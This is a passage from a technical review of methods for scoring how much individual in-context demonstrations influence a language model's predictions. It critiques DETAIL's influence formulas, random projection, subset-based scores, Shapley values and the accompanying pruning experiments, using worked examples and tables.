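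This example is small enough that we can check the scores by deleting each review in turn. Without the third review, the weight for comedies rises from 0.25 to 0.67, and the query's loss (half the squared error) falls by 0.226. Without the first review, the two remaining comedy labels cancel out, so the weight drops to 0 and the loss rises by 0.219. Deleting the documentary review does not change the query's loss. The scores therefore have the right signs and ranking, but the first review's score of 0.141 is well below its actual effect of 0.219.

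The gap has the same cause as in the classical formula, which assumes only a tiny change in weight. For a ridge regression with fixed representations, Benihaddadene and colleagues derive the exact effect of deletion on the surrogate's loss:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{s_i}{1 - h_i} + \frac{(m_q^{\top} H^{-1} m_i)^2 \, \lVert r_i \rVert^2}{2(1 - h_i)^2}.$$

For the first review this is $0.188 + 0.031 = 0.219$, which matches the refit. The formula reuses quantities already needed for the score, so the exact effect takes almost no extra computation.

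The correction matters more when leverage is high. The average leverage is below $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, so a table with 4,096 rows and 512 dimensions has an average leverage below 0.125, and the first-order score is close to the exact effect for most rows. With 20 demonstrations in 1,000 dimensions and a small penalty, leverages approach 1. For self-influence, the exact effect is $(1 - h_i/2)/(1 - h_i)^2$ times the score. That factor is about 1.2 at a leverage of 0.1 and 55 at a leverage of 0.9, so small differences between high leverages can change the ranking. Benihaddadene and colleagues warn that the first-order score is inaccurate when there are fewer demonstrations than dimensions, which is usual for language model prompts.

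### What the penalty does to *DETAIL*'s scores

The formula in *DETAIL* gives different numbers for the same four reviews. It adds $\lambda\beta = (0.25,\ 0.5)$ to both gradients.

| Demonstration | TICDA score | *DETAIL* score | Change in query loss on deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, comedy | 0.141 | 0.188 | +0.219 |
| 2, comedy | 0.141 | 0.188 | +0.219 |
| 3, comedy (wrong label) | −0.234 | −0.063 | −0.226 |
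| 4, documentary | 0 | −0.031 | 0 |

The documentary now has a negative score, although deleting it has no effect on the query. The mislabelled review appears to do only a third as much harm as a correct one does good, although the actual effects are nearly equal in size. The ranking stays the same, so removing a fixed number of the lowest-scoring demonstrations would give the same prompt. But removing every demonstration with a negative score would also remove the only documentary.

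The difference comes from what each method counts as a demonstration's loss. An influence function estimates the effect of removing one example's loss from the objective. Benihaddadene and colleagues count only the squared error, so their score estimates the effect of refitting with one fewer demonstration and the same penalty. As they point out, *DETAIL* counts the whole penalty as part of each demonstration's loss, although the fitted objective contains the penalty only once, so removing one demonstration's loss also removes the penalty. In the example, dropping the documentary and the penalty together would raise the weight for comedies from 0.25 to 0.33 and slightly improve the prediction for the query. The documentary's negative score reflects this improvement, which comes entirely from removing the penalty.

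Including the penalty in each point's loss can be valid. Koh and Liang also do this, but their Hessian averages the same losses, so deleting one of $n$ points removes only $1/n$ of the total penalty. *DETAIL* first writes the Hessian with $\lambda I$ inside a sum over all $n$ demonstrations, but the next line includes it only once. For a prompt with 20 demonstrations, the penalty differs by a factor of 20 between the two lines.

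Benihaddadene and colleagues also show how adding $\lambda\beta$ changes a single demonstration's gradient. At the minimum of the objective, the gradients of the squared errors and the penalty sum to zero, so $\lambda\beta$ equals minus the sum of the demonstrations' gradients. Adding it to the gradient of demonstration $i$ cancels that demonstration's own term and leaves minus the sum of all the others. For example, the documentary's gradient in *DETAIL* is $(0.25,\ 0)$, which lies entirely in the direction of the comedies.

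The consequences can be more serious for self-influence. Suppose a prompt has fewer demonstrations than dimensions, their representations are linearly independent, and the penalty is close to zero. Working through the formulas shows that a demonstration's self-influence in *DETAIL* then approaches the sum of the values $T_j$ of all the other demonstrations. Ranking the demonstrations by self-influence therefore gives the exact reverse of ranking them by $T_i$.

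Neither paper reports this reversal, and *DETAIL* reports good detection of wrong labels under nearly the same conditions, with 20 demonstrations, 1,000 dimensions and a penalty of $10^{-9}$. Rounding error might explain the discrepancy. 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so it can't resolve a difference of a billionth between a prediction and a label of 1. The scores in the experiment may therefore differ considerably from the formula's exact values. Anyone who reimplements the method should check whether its self-influence scores rank known errors high or low.

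### Random projection

Inverting $H$ accounts for most of the linear algebra and takes on the order of $d^3$ operations. Reducing the representations from $d = 4{,}096$ to $d' = 1{,}000$ dimensions cuts that number by a factor of about 69, and *DETAIL* reports that its computation becomes ten times as fast. The intuition is that fitting 20 labels doesn't require 4,096 weights. To shorten the vectors, the method multiplies each representation by a $d \times d'$ matrix whose entries are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/d'$, so each new number is a random mixture of all the old ones.

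To justify this step, *DETAIL* cites the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. The lemma states that for $n$ points and any $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, there is a map into $d'$ dimensions that changes every squared distance between two points by a factor of at most $1 \pm \epsilon$, as long as

$$d' \ge \frac{24}{3\epsilon^2 - 2\epsilon^3} \log n .$$

A random matrix like the one described above is the standard way to construct such a map. With 20 points and 1,000 dimensions, $\epsilon$ is about 0.164, so squared distances change by at most about 16%.

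That justification is weaker than it seems, because influence scores aren't distances. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* that projection changes the matrix that must be inverted. A direction in which the demonstrations hardly vary adds almost nothing to the distances between them, yet the inverse gives that direction the greatest weight. So a projection can preserve every distance reasonably well and still distort the scores.

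Without a penalty, the projection must keep apart all the directions that the training gradients span, so its dimension $d'$ must be at least the rank of the curvature matrix (the Hessian or an approximation to it). If $d'$ is smaller, no general guarantee is possible. With a penalty, the required $d'$ depends on the "effective dimension".

$$d_\lambda = \sum_j \frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j + \lambda},$$

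where the $\lambda_j$ are the eigenvalues of that matrix before the penalty is added. A direction with an eigenvalue well above the penalty counts almost fully, and one well below it hardly counts. In the example with the four reviews, the eigenvalues are 3 and 1 and the penalty is 1, so the effective dimension is $0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25$.

This is a better argument for *DETAIL*'s projection than the lemma. With 20 demonstrations, the rank is at most 20 however long the vectors are, and the effective dimension can't exceed the rank. In experiments with image classifiers, Hu and colleagues found that projecting to 10 to 100 times the effective dimension was enough. For 20 demonstrations that means at most 200 to 2,000 dimensions, a range that includes the 1,000 that worked best in *DETAIL*. The theory doesn't cover *DETAIL* exactly. It assumes the gradients are fixed before projection, but *DETAIL*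 projects before fitting the regression, which also changes the residuals. On tabular data, Benihaddadene and colleagues shortened the representations from 512 to 102 dimensions with almost no loss of quality.

Projection causes another problem for query influence. Twenty demonstrations span at most 20 of the 4,096 dimensions, and the query's representation almost certainly has a part outside that span. The exact score ignores this part because the demonstrations contain no information about it. A random projection mixes it with the rest, so some of it leaks into the score. Hu and colleagues prove that the leakage shrinks with the square root of the number of dimensions kept, but their bound grows as the penalty gets smaller. Self-influence, for which *DETAIL* uses its smallest penalty, avoids the problem because it doesn't involve a query.

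For short prompts, one can avoid both the projection and the large inversion with the "push-through identity", which Hu and colleagues use in their proofs:

$$(M^{\top} M + \lambda I)^{-1} M^{\top} = M^{\top} (M M^{\top} + \lambda I)^{-1}.$$

The matrix inverted on the left side of the identity has one row per dimension, and the one on the right has one row per demonstration. *DETAIL* computes the weights $\beta$ using the second kind of matrix, which is 20 by 20 for a prompt with 20 demonstrations, but then inverts the larger matrix $H$ for the scores. The identity would work there too, since it gives $H^{-1} m_i$ for every demonstration at once. For a table with 4,096 rows and 512 dimensions, $H$ is the smaller matrix, so inverting it directly takes less computation.

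### Fixed representations

Both methods hold the representations from the full prompt fixed, so their scores omit how a deletion changes the other vectors. In a language model, this may make the scores less reliable for early demonstrations than for late ones. Removing the first of 20 demonstrations can change the vectors of the other 19 and the query, while removing the last changes only the query's. In the tabular models, every row's representation depends on the whole context, so any deletion can affect all the others.

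Benihaddadene and colleagues defend the simplification by arguing that one row is a tiny fraction of a context with thousands of rows, and they measured only small shifts in contexts of that size. This argument is weaker for a prompt with 20 demonstrations, where each one is 5% of the examples. *DETAIL* doesn't discuss the issue.

One can separate this error from the error of using a surrogate at all by deleting a demonstration, running the model on the shorter prompt, and refitting the regression to the new representations. The difference between the refitted regression's result and the deletion formula's result with the old representations measures the error from keeping those representations fixed. The difference between the refitted regression's result and the change in the model's own loss measures the error from using a surrogate. Both comparisons need a new run of the model for every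 deletion, so they suit tests on a sample of prompts rather than everyday scoring.

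## Measuring influence by prompting with different sets of examples

Anyone who can send prompts to a model can measure how its answers change when the examples change, without fitting a surrogate regression. This requires no access to hidden states, so it works on a black-box model, and the scores describe that model rather than a stand-in. The simplest such measurement is the leave-one-out effect, but it covers one prompt at a time and misses the influence of duplicated examples. The alternative is to try many sets of examples and work out how much each example contributes from the results.

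### Random subsets

Nguyen and Wong (2023), in *In-context Example Selection with Influences*, start from a pool of labelled examples. They draw $k$ of them at random, put them in a prompt, and measure the model's accuracy on a set of labelled queries. After repeating this for $M$ subsets, they define the in-context influence of example $x_j$ as the mean accuracy of the prompts with it minus the mean accuracy of the prompts without it:

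$$\mathcal{I}(x_j) = \frac{1}{N_j}\sum_{S_i \ni x_j} f(S_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{M - N_j}\sum_{S_i \not\ni x_j} f(S_i).$$

Here $f(S_i)$ is the accuracy with subset $S_i$, and $N_j$ is the number of subsets that contain $x_j$. The other examples vary at random, so their effects should roughly cancel out.

Take the four film reviews from the opening example and suppose that each prompt holds two of them. There are six possible prompts, with these invented accuracies:

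| Reviews in the prompt | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 2, 4 | 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 84 | 66 | 57 | 84 | 69 | 54 |

Each review appears in three prompts and is missing from three.

| Review | Mean with it | Mean without it | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, the jokes land | 69 | 69 | 0 |
| 2, two hours I will never get back | 79 | 59 | +20 |
| 3, a warm and funny family film | 68 | 70 | −2 |
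| 4, dull from the first scene (wrong label) | 60 | 78 | −18 |

The second review scores highest because it is the only one with the label "negative", and the mislabelled review scores lowest. But the third review scores below zero even though it appears in one of the two best prompts. When every prompt holds the same number of examples, including one means leaving out another, so the score compares an example with its possible replacements. If the scores are computed over all subsets of a given size, they always add up to zero.

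A negative in-context influence means that an example is worse than the average alternative in the pool, while a negative leave-one-out effect means that the prompt works better without the example. In-context influences therefore suit choosing examples from a pool, but deleting every example with a negative influence would be a bad way to prune a prompt.

Nguyen and Wong report results for 8 language models (their list has only 7) on 9 tasks. The models are open and have 6 to 30 billion parameters, and newer models have since superseded them. Each task had a pool of 400 examples, and each prompt held as many as would fit, between 10 and 52. Each example appeared in at least 30 prompts on average. The researchers then built prompts from the highest-scoring examples and compared them with prompts built by other methods, such as choosing examples similar to the queries. Among seven methods,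 in-context influence had an average rank of about 3, compared with 3.6 for reusing the best subset seen during scoring and 4.4 for random choice.

They also compared prompts drawn from the top fifth of the examples with prompts drawn from the bottom fifth. The largest gap was 16.3 percentage points, for LLaMA-13B on the science questions of OpenBookQA, but the median across the 36 combinations of model and task in their table of gaps was about 2 points. In six of the 36, the bottom fifth did better. Three of those six come from a task with only 154 test queries, so some of this is probably noise. The scores helped most in prompts with at least eight examples. In prompts with one or a few, choosing examples by score sometimes did worse than other selection methods.

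Some of the low-scoring examples were clearly faulty. One wrongly stated that "tea" has different senses in "buy some tea" and "Would you like some tea?". Its influence on LLaMA-7B was −0.7 points, which is small because it was one of 32 examples in a prompt. Effects of that size are hard to measure because accuracy varies widely between prompts. A separate study of GPT-J found that sentiment classification accuracy had a standard deviation of 11 points across random 4-example prompts, so a mean over 30 such prompts has a standard error of about 2 points.

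### Conditional accuracy and datamodels

That study, *Data Curation Alone Can Stabilize In-context Learning* (Chang and Jia, 2022), scores an example by its conditional accuracy, the mean accuracy of the prompts that contain it. This ranks examples in the same order as in-context influence. If $A$ is the mean accuracy of all prompts and an example appears in a fraction $p$ of them, its influence is its conditional accuracy minus $A$, divided by $1 - p$. For the second film review, this gives $(79 - 69)/0.5 = 20$.

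Chang and Jia scored pools of 1,000 examples on five classification tasks with two open models, GPT-J and OPT-13B. They kept the 20 best examples for each task and built prompts from three or four of them, chosen at random. Average accuracy was 7.7 points higher than with prompts drawn from the whole pool. For GPT-J on film reviews, average accuracy rose from 77.8% to 86.7%, and accuracy with the worst of 50 prompts rose from 50.8% to 68.2%.

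In another experiment they paired every input with every possible label, so at least half the examples in the pool had wrong labels, and again selected examples by conditional accuracy. With the selected examples, GPT-J's average accuracy over the five tasks was 71.3%, compared with 65.2% for random prompts from the correctly labelled pool, even though some of the selected examples had wrong labels. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that an example's label is right. This fits Min and colleagues' finding that models often make little use of the pairing between inputs and labels, and it means that finding harmful examples and finding wrong labels are partly separate problems.

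A datamodel is a regression that predicts the result of a prompt from the examples in it. Nguyen and Wong fit

$$f(S) \approx \theta_0 + \sum_{j \in S} \theta_j$$

and use the weight $\theta_j$ as the score of example $j$. Unlike the surrogate regression in *DETAIL*, this one has no access to the text or to the model's activations, only to the list of examples in each prompt. For the film reviews, least squares gives an intercept of 69 and weights of 0, 15, −1.5 and −13.5, if we require the weights to add up to zero. It predicts 84% for reviews 1 and 2, which is exact, and 70.5% for reviews 2 and 4, where the measured accuracy is 69%.

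These weights are three quarters of the influences because the example includes every possible pair. With a random sample of subsets, the regression can do better. If an example happened to appear mostly alongside mislabelled ones, its influence will be too low, but the regression can attribute the low accuracy to the mislabelled examples. In practice, the two methods had almost the same average rank.

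The datamodels also predicted accuracy well on subsets that Nguyen and Wong had held out, with strong correlations on most tasks. A plain sum of weights couldn't do this if the examples interacted heavily. So for random prompts from a fixed pool, it seems reasonable to divide the credit among individual examples.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. For a demonstration $i$ out of $n$, with $U(S)$ the accuracy of a prompt that contains the set $S$, it is

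$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{U(S \cup \{i\}) - U(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}.$$

Equivalently, the Shapley value of demonstration $i$ is the average change in accuracy from adding $i$ to the prompt. The average is taken over all orders in which the demonstrations can be added, one at a time, to an initially empty prompt.

Averaging over all the orders in which examples can be added handles duplicates by splitting the credit between them. Suppose one copy of a review raises accuracy from 50% to 90% and a second copy adds nothing. Whichever copy is added first gets all 40 points. Each copy comes first in half of the orders, so each has a value of 20 points.

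Exact Shapley values require a result for every subset of the demonstrations, and 20 demonstrations have about a million subsets. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Valuation based on Shapley Values*, therefore estimate the values from random samples. They also train a small regression that predicts a prompt's value from its text, so new prompts need no sampling. They designed the regression for ensembles, in which a model answers several prompts separately and a vote combines the answers. Their argument for it treats the result as an average of independent predictions, which doesn't describe demonstrations that share one prompt.

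Xie, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *DemoShapley*, apply the sampling method to demonstrations. They draw some at random, shuffle them, and add them one by one to a prompt that starts with only the task instruction. A variant, Beta-DemoShapley, gives more weight to changes made while the prompt is still short. Their pseudocode departs from the definition of the Shapley value by skipping changes below a threshold instead of counting them as zero, so a demonstration that adds 5 points in one order and nothing in nine others gets a value of 5 rather than 0.5.

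They tested the scores on three open models and one closed model, GPT-3.5-Turbo. In one test, they flipped 10 labels in a pool of 100 demonstrations for classifying toxic text. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the 20 demonstrations with the lowest DemoShapley values included 7 of the 10 flipped labels. The lowest 20 included 6 when ranked by leave-one-out and 5 when ranked by either conditional accuracy or in-context influence, while a random 20 would include 2 on average. On a data set about people's incomes, conditional accuracy did better than DemoShapley, with 6 against 5.

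When Xie and colleagues added the highest-valued demonstrations to Llama3-8B's prompt for classifying toxic text, accuracy reached 86.7% with DemoShapley, 85.0% with conditional accuracy, 84.3% with in-context influence and 80.3% with leave-one-out. With the lowest-valued demonstrations, it was 21.0%, 27.7%, 33.0% and 40.7%, respectively. In another test, they prompted GPT-J with 32 demonstrations from film reviews and asked it to classify financial news. Accuracy was 67.4% with demonstrations selected using DemoShapley, 63.2% with those selected using conditional accuracy and 56.8% with random ones.

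It is hard to say how much of DemoShapley's advantage is real. Conditional accuracy and in-context influence should rank examples almost identically, so the gap between their results roughly indicates the noise. For the lowest-valued demonstrations on an emotion data set, Mistral-7B's accuracy differed by 10.8 percentage points between the two methods (14.2% versus 25.0%). DemoShapley's lead over conditional accuracy is usually much smaller than that.

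### What happens to order

To measure the effect of position, Nguyen and Wong divided 100 examples into four groups, prompted OPT-6.7B with four examples at a time in all 24 possible orders, and computed a separate influence for every example at every position. The average size of the influences was about 2 points larger at the last position than at the first, and the scores also varied most at the last position. The same example can thus help or harm more when it comes right before the query.

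Most of the methods average out the effect of position. In-context influence, conditional accuracy and Nguyen and Wong's datamodels have no term for it. Xie and colleagues describe DemoShapley as accounting for order, but it does so only by averaging over random orders, so its values don't show where to put a demonstration.

The exception is Chang and Jia's datamodel, which has a separate weight for each example at each position. It predicts the margin for each query, which is the model's raw score for the correct label minus its highest score for a wrong one. Subtracting log-probabilities gives the same margin, so an API that returns the probability of every label is enough. Chang and Jia then rank the examples by counting each one's positive weights over all queries and positions, which discards the position information. Selecting examples this way raised average accuracy by 6.3 points,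 slightly less than selecting them by simple conditional accuracy. To learn how an example works in one particular order, a user would have to keep the separate weights or measure the leave-one-out effect in that prompt.

### Predicting the results of subsets

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation*, also score demonstrations by random subsets but avoid running the model on most of them. They choose one subset $S_0$ as an anchor, run the model on it with each labelled query $x$, and keep both the output $f$ and its gradient. The gradient is with respect to the input embeddings $\phi$, the vectors that stand for the prompt's tokens before the first layer. For any other subset $S$, they estimate

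$$f(\phi(S,x)) \approx f(\phi(S_0,x)) + \nabla_{\phi} f(\phi(S_0,x)) \cdot \big(\phi(S,x) - \phi(S_0,x)\big).$$

Calculating the difference in embeddings takes almost no computation, so one anchor is enough to estimate the loss for thousands of subsets. A demonstration's score is the mean estimated loss of the subsets that contain it, like conditional accuracy but with loss as the measure. The loss estimate is a first-order approximation, as an influence function is, but it approximates the effect of changing the prompt instead of the weight on a training point.

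The reported error is mostly below 1%. On DeepSeek-7B it ranged from 0.21% for subsets close to the anchor to 1.40% for the most distant ones. These figures understate the typical error because Zhang and colleagues square the relative error before averaging it. Taking square roots gives about 5% and 12%, which could easily exceed the difference between two good subsets. Averaging over many subsets should remove some of this error, and the selections worked well. On film reviews, they raised the F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) from 76.9 with random demonstrations to 91.6.

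On a coin-flip reasoning task, the estimates needed 19.7 times less computation than running the model on every random subset, and on film reviews they needed 10.8 times less. The reduction was up to 37.7 times for forward selection, which builds a prompt by repeatedly adding whichever demonstration lowers the loss most. But the method needs gradients through the whole model, so it can't be used on a black-box model.

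### Influence on other tasks

In April 2026 Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, proposed an in-context influence score with a different purpose. They want to choose data for fine-tuning, and they judge an example by how much it helps with related tasks when it is the only demonstration in the prompt. They first measure the difficulty of a task with instruction $x$ and reference answer $y$ as a ratio of perplexities (perplexity is high when the model finds a text improbable):

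$$\text{difficulty}(y \mid x) = \frac{\text{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\text{PPL}(y)}.$$

A demonstration's influence on that task is the drop in difficulty when the demonstration precedes the instruction. If the answer's perplexity is 20 on its own, 8 after the instruction, and 6 after the demonstration and the instruction, difficulty falls from 8/20 = 0.4 to 6/20 = 0.3, so the influence is 0.1. The final score is a weighted average over several related tasks, with more weight on less similar ones.

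Models fine-tuned on the top-scoring 10% of the data beat models fine-tuned on all of it in most pairwise comparisons. Difficult examples tended to be somewhat more influential, with rank correlations of 0.39 and 0.26 on two data sets. The paper's abstract describes this relation as negative, but its table shows the opposite.

A score based on single examples is a weak guide for pruning a prompt because it can't detect redundancy between examples. Chang and Jia tested a similar shortcut, ranking examples by accuracy in one-example prompts. Choosing examples this way raised GPT-J's average accuracy in longer prompts by 1.8 points, while choosing them by conditional accuracy raised it by 7.2.

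### The cost in model calls

Suppose a prompt has 20 demonstrations and the user has 200 labelled queries. One call is one prompt with one query. In the table, each score that relies on random sampling uses 30 measurements, and methods with a fixed subset size use subsets of 10 demonstrations.

| Method | Calls or equivalent runs | Works through an API? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 4,200 | yes |
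| In-context influence or conditional accuracy | 12,000 | yes |
| Datamodel with a weight per position | 120,000 | if it returns label probabilities |
| DemoShapley | 120,200 | yes |
| Exact Shapley values | 210 million | in theory |
| Gradient estimation with 5 anchors | 3,000 | no |
| *DETAIL* | 200 | no |

Larger pools of examples require more calls. With 400 examples, 200 queries and 30 appearances per example, Nguyen and Wong's set-up takes about 46,000 calls with 52 examples per prompt and 240,000 with 10. The number of tokens is similar, since the shorter prompts contain proportionally less text.

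Whether this cost is worth paying depends mainly on how often the user will reuse the prompt. If demonstrations make up nearly all of the prompt's length and the price is proportional to length, the 4,200 leave-one-out calls cost as much as 4,000 calls with the full prompt. If the scores allow the user to remove half the demonstrations, the savings cover the cost of the measurement after 8,000 further calls. This takes about 12,000 calls for in-context influence and about 126,000 for DemoShapley, even though DemoShapley's prompts contain only half the demonstrations on average.

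### When to measure directly

A company that sends the same prompt a million times should measure influence on the model it uses. Measuring costs little compared with those million calls, and the company doesn't have to assume that scores from another model carry over. If the API returns label probabilities, leave-one-out is a sensible start, with scores measured again after each batch of deletions to catch duplicates. If the API returns only answers, deleting one example will often change too few of them to show an effect. Random subsets are then the better choice because they change much more of the prompt at once.

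Direct measurement is also preferable when the only available source model is very different from the target. Nguyen and Wong found that their seven models rarely agreed on which examples were most and least helpful. On any task, all seven shared at most four of these examples. Requiring all seven to agree is a strict test, and models from the same family did overlap a fair amount, but the result is still a reason to doubt that scores from an arbitrary open model will carry over to a closed one.

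Scores from an open model make more sense when the prompt changes with every request, leaving no time for thousands of calls, or when the user will run the prompt only a few hundred times. Even then, the user can do a partial check with only 400 calls by pruning the prompt with those scores, then running the old and new versions on the closed model with the same 200 labelled queries. This won't reliably detect a loss of one or two points, but it will reveal a large one.

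## Tests on open models: damaging, detecting, removing and reordering examples

The experiments in *DETAIL* (2024) change a prompt according to its influence scores and measure the effect on accuracy. Most use Vicuna-7b or Llama-2-13b and prompts with 20 demonstrations from one of four data sets. AG News contains news items on four topics, SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes contain positive and negative film reviews, and Subj contains opinions and plot descriptions.

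### A small transformer and handwritten digits

The researchers began with a small transformer built to fit the theory. They trained it on prompts that show images of the digits 0 and 1 and label each digit with a random letter from A to E. The letters change from prompt to prompt, so the transformer has to learn them from the demonstrations. Each token holds both an image's 784 pixels and its letter, much as in the construction by von Oswald and colleagues.

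In one example, nine demonstrations precede an image of a 0, for which the correct letter is E. Deleting the five demonstrations with the highest query influence removes most of the zeros, and the transformer gives the wrong letter. Deleting the five with the lowest query influence leaves three zeros, and the answer stays correct. Over 1,013 prompts, accuracy fell faster when the researchers removed the highest-scored demonstrations than the lowest-scored ones.

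In this task, the helpful demonstrations are the ones that show the same digit as the query, so any score that favours demonstrations of that digit would pass the test.

### Damaging a prompt

For language models, the researchers scored the 20 demonstrations in each prompt, then either removed ten or gave ten a wrong label. They used 20 random prompts with one query each and repeated the experiment 20 times. The table gives the resulting accuracy for two combinations of model and data set.

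| Model and data set | Damage | Ten highest-scored | Ten at random | Ten lowest-scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b, AG News | removed | 0.145 | 0.360 | 0.525 |
| Llama-2-7b, AG News | wrong label | 0.150 | 0.325 | 0.520 |
| Falcon-7b, Rotten Tomatoes | removed | 0.475 | 0.620 | 0.780 |
| Falcon-7b, Rotten Tomatoes | wrong label | 0.225 | 0.445 | 0.590 |

Damaging the highest-scored demonstrations hurt performance most for all three models in this test, including Llama-2-13b, on all four data sets.

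The gaps are large, but the test gives the scores a big advantage. Query influence uses the query's correct label, and the researchers then measured accuracy on that same query. A demonstration with the same label as the query tends to score high, because it pushes the prediction towards the correct letter. An AG News prompt has about five such demonstrations. If all of them are among the ten highest-scored, removing those ten leaves no example of the correct letter. That would explain why accuracy drops to 0.145, well below the 0.25 expected from guessing randomly among four letters.

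A useful control would be to remove demonstrations that share the query's label, without computing influence. *DETAIL* doesn't report this control, which might well produce a similar gap. The damage tests therefore show that the scores are directionally correct, but not how much information they add beyond the labels.

### Finding wrong labels

Self-influence doesn't use a query, so this problem doesn't arise when the task is to find wrong labels. The researchers drew 100 prompts of 20 demonstrations, changed four labels in each to a wrong class, and ranked the demonstrations by self-influence. Checking four of the 20 at random would find 0.8 wrong labels on average. Checking in order of self-influence found the wrong labels much sooner than random checking, with both Vicuna-7b and Llama-2-13b. Leave-one-out did little better than chance and took about ten times as long.

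Leave-one-out did poorly partly because it measured the change in loss on only the single query at the end of the prompt. That change isn't a good measure of whether a label is wrong, because a wrong label may have no effect on that query, and a correct demonstration from a different class may make the prediction worse. Leave-one-out did much better than chance in the toxic-text test by Xie and colleagues, which used accuracy over a set of queries. Averaging over queries would have been fairer here too, although it would have made leave-one-out even slower.

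The success of self-influence also needs confirmation, because Benihaddadene and colleagues later found that *DETAIL*'s version did no better than chance on tabular models.

### Pruning for unseen queries

The pruning test is closer to practical use because the researchers scored demonstrations on one set of queries and measured accuracy on another. In each trial, they drew 20 demonstrations, gave five of them wrong labels, and added up each demonstration's query influence over 20 labelled validation queries. They then removed the lowest-scored demonstrations and measured accuracy on 120 other queries. Accuracy stayed level or rose, whereas removing the highest-scored demonstrations lowered it.

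The gap between the two was wider for Llama-2-13b than for Vicuna-7b. *DETAIL* attributes this to a better internal optimizer in the larger model. But a model that is better at the task also has more accuracy to lose, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The paper also compares several ways of choosing which 10 of the 20 demonstrations to remove, apparently with the same five wrong labels. The table gives the accuracy on each data set and the scoring time on Subj.

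| Method | Subj | SST-2 | Rotten Tomatoes | AG News | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DETAIL* | 0.747 | 0.607 | 0.555 | 0.412 | 5.2 |
| Sentence-embedding similarity | 0.671 | 0.460 | 0.435 | 0.355 | 3.0 |
| LIME | 0.665 | 0.476 | 0.435 | 0.368 | 393 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.658 | 0.458 | 0.442 | 0.351 | 593 |
| Datamodel | 0.658 | 0.477 | 0.484 | 0.373 | 746 |
| Random | 0.654 | 0.469 | 0.457 | 0.379 | – |
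| In-context influence | 0.583 | 0.513 | 0.520 | 0.392 | 54 |
| InfICL | 0.556 | 0.493 | 0.498 | 0.361 | 9.4 |

Sentence-embedding similarity compares texts using vectors from a separate encoder, so its scores don't depend on the language model. InfICL, which Vinay M. S., Minh-Hao Van and Xintao Wu proposed in 2024, is the method most similar to *DETAIL*. It also computes influence in a small classifier, but the classifier's inputs are embeddings from a smaller language model. On Subj, InfICL did almost ten points worse than random removal.

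*DETAIL* has the highest accuracy on all four data sets. Standard errors are roughly 1.5 to 3 points, so its lead over the best rival is fairly clear on Subj (7.6 points) and SST-2 (9.4 points) but could be noise on Rotten Tomatoes (3.5 points) and AG News (2.0 points). The paper also reports two different accuracies for InfICL on AG News in what appears to be the same setting, 0.361 in the main comparison and 0.416 in an appendix. The higher figure would put InfICL slightly ahead of *DETAIL*.

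The comparison favours *DETAIL* because it ran in-context influence with 100 prompts and $k = 1$, which in Nguyen and Wong's notation means one demonstration per prompt. Chang and Jia's results showed that scores from one-demonstration prompts are a weak guide for longer prompts.

The comparison also omits leave-one-out. Running it for 20 demonstrations on 20 validation queries takes 420 runs of the model. *DETAIL* needed 5.2 seconds for 20 queries on Subj, so one run takes at most about 0.26 seconds, and 420 runs would take under two minutes. That would be slower than *DETAIL* but faster than LIME, integrated gradients or the datamodel.

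### Why scores for single tokens did badly

Integrated gradients and LIME both score tokens. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients of the model's output along a path from a blank input to the actual one. LIME removes random parts of the input and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. *DETAIL* scored each demonstration by adding up the scores of its tokens, and both methods did about as well as removing demonstrations at random. The paper suggests that methods designed for tokens generalise poorly to whole demonstrations.

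*Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) tests token scores on tasks where one known demonstration settles which rule is correct. In one task, a demonstration that turns two letters into four fits both "add two letters" and "double the letters". Only one demonstration in the prompt, which turns three letters into five, rules out doubling. A method succeeds if it ranks this demonstration among the top two. The researchers fine-tuned six open models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, to solve the tasks.

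Integrated gradients was the least accurate of the gradient-based methods on all six tasks. Attention weights also did badly, as they did in *DETAIL*'s pruning test. But gradient norm, which measures the size of the gradient at each token, often did best among the methods that don't delete anything. Ye and colleagues summed the token scores the same way for both gradient norm and integrated gradients, so summing can't fully explain why integrated gradients failed. They suspect the problem is the path it follows from a blank prompt to the real one, since the inputs along the way may not represent the same task.

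Gradient norm is never negative, so it can't distinguish harmful demonstrations from helpful ones and wouldn't solve the pruning problem. Its results also varied a lot between tasks and models. The study didn't include LIME.

Even deleting examples one at a time sometimes failed to identify the decisive demonstration. Without it, the models fell back on a default rule, so their answers stayed correct when that rule was the right one. On one task, Gemma-2-2B without the decisive demonstration still got 98% of the cases right when the correct rule was its default, but 0.5% when it wasn't. A small leave-one-out effect can therefore mean that the model would have guessed correctly without the demonstration.

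### Accuracies below one half

After random pruning, accuracy was 0.469 on SST-2 and 0.457 on Rotten Tomatoes. Both data sets have two classes of about equal size, so always answering with the same letter would give about 0.5. *DETAIL* doesn't discuss this comparison.

Wrong labels alone can't explain it, because correct labels should still outnumber wrong ones by about three to one after random pruning. In a more extreme case from the damage tests, the researchers gave ten random demonstrations from Rotten Tomatoes a wrong label, and the accuracy of Llama-2-7b was 0.235. Half of the labels were then wrong, so the letters carried almost no information about the classes, but a model that always answered A or B should still average about 0.5.

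So either the models often answered with something other than the two letters, or the wrong labels included other letters. The first is possible because the researchers took each model's most probable next token, which needn't be A or B. If that happened, some of *DETAIL*'s lead may come from prompts that make the model answer in the right format, rather than from prompts that help it learn the classes better.

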